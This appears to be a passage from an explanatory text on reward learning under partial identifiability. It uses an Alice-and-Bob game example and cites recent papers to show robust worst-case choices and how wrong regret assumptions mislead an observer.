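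Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that most methods pick an arbitrary reward from the set that fits the data and treat it as the true one. They recommend first deciding what the reward is for, then choosing the option with the least bad worst case across the set. They call the size of that worst case the data's "uninformativeness" for that purpose, and the observer can calculate it before acting.

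For example, suppose Bob wants to choose an opening, knowing only that A's advantage is between −0.03 and 0.63. If he always plays A, he loses at most 0.033 per game. If he plays A 95% of the time and B 5% of the time, he loses at most 0.032, whichever opening is better. These are exactly Alice's frequencies, so without further information his safest choice is to copy her.

If he wants to know the size of the advantage instead, the safest estimate is the middle of the range, 0.30, which could be off by 0.33. If a rule change takes 0.1 off the reward for opening with A, the safest choice is to play A only 80% of the time, with a worst loss of 0.11 per game. The same range is therefore about three times less useful in the changed game than in the original. Lazzati and Metelli show that the safest reward to report may lie outside the feasible set.

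Watching for longer doesn't always narrow the set of possible rewards. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) study a leader who commits to a strategy and a follower who responds to it. If the observer sees only responses to one fixed strategy, it may be unable to find a good strategy for the leader, however much data it has. If the leader can vary its strategy to test the follower, its loss from not knowing the follower's reward shrinks roughly as 1/√K after K rounds. For this result, they assume that the follower chooses by softmax with a known temperature, so even a fairly complete model of behaviour can leave the reward ambiguous if the observed situations are too similar.

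### When the learner loses more than the observer assumed

If Alice's regret exceeds Bob's limit, his range may not include the true value. A softmax learner with a fixed β is a simple example, because it never stops choosing worse actions. Suppose Alice already knows both openings, has β = 5, and plays B in 5% of her games because A's advantage is 0.59, while Bob assumes that her regret is at most √T.

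| Games | Alice's actual regret | Bob's limit | Bob's ceiling for A's advantage (true value 0.59) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 | 32 | 0.63 |
| 10,000 | 294 | 100 | 0.20 |
| 100,000 | 2,944 | 316 | 0.06 |

After 1,000 games, Bob's range contains the truth. With more data, the range narrows and no longer contains it, but Bob can't tell, because indifference between the openings always fits the data. The data might show that the limit is too low only in settings like the auctions, where the observer can calculate what other actions would have paid.

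Starting to watch partway through can have the same effect. In an earlier example, Alice had played A 400 times when someone showed her B. Out of curiosity, she played B in 65 of the next 100 games, although A was better by 0.20. She lost 13 in those games, well below the limit of √500 ≈ 22 for all 500 games. But if Bob saw only the last 100 games and applies the limit to those, he allows her a loss of only 10. He then concludes that A's advantage is between −0.29 and 0.15, a range that excludes the true value and lies mostly below zero, in B's favour.

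The low-regret assumption can also fail for people because they regularly act against their own wishes. If the smoker in the previous section really wants to quit, he has high regret by his own standards, and an observer who assumes low regret will get his wishes wrong. Feasible-set methods have the same weakness. Kim and colleagues' theorems assume that the declared limits don't exclude any of the rewards the observer is looking for, but a limit that is too tight can exclude some of them.

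Raising the limit makes this mistake less likely but widens the range. In Alice's game, doubling f doubles both ends of the range, and any limit of 50 or more removes the upper end altogether. Bob can avoid choosing a single limit by plotting the range against the regret allowed, as Nekipelov and colleagues do. The plot shows how large the regret would have to be before a conclusion fails. For Alice's 1,000 games, the claim that B is no more than 0.1 better than A holds unless her regret was above 95, but the claim that A is no more than 0.1 better than B fails if her regret could have been above 5.
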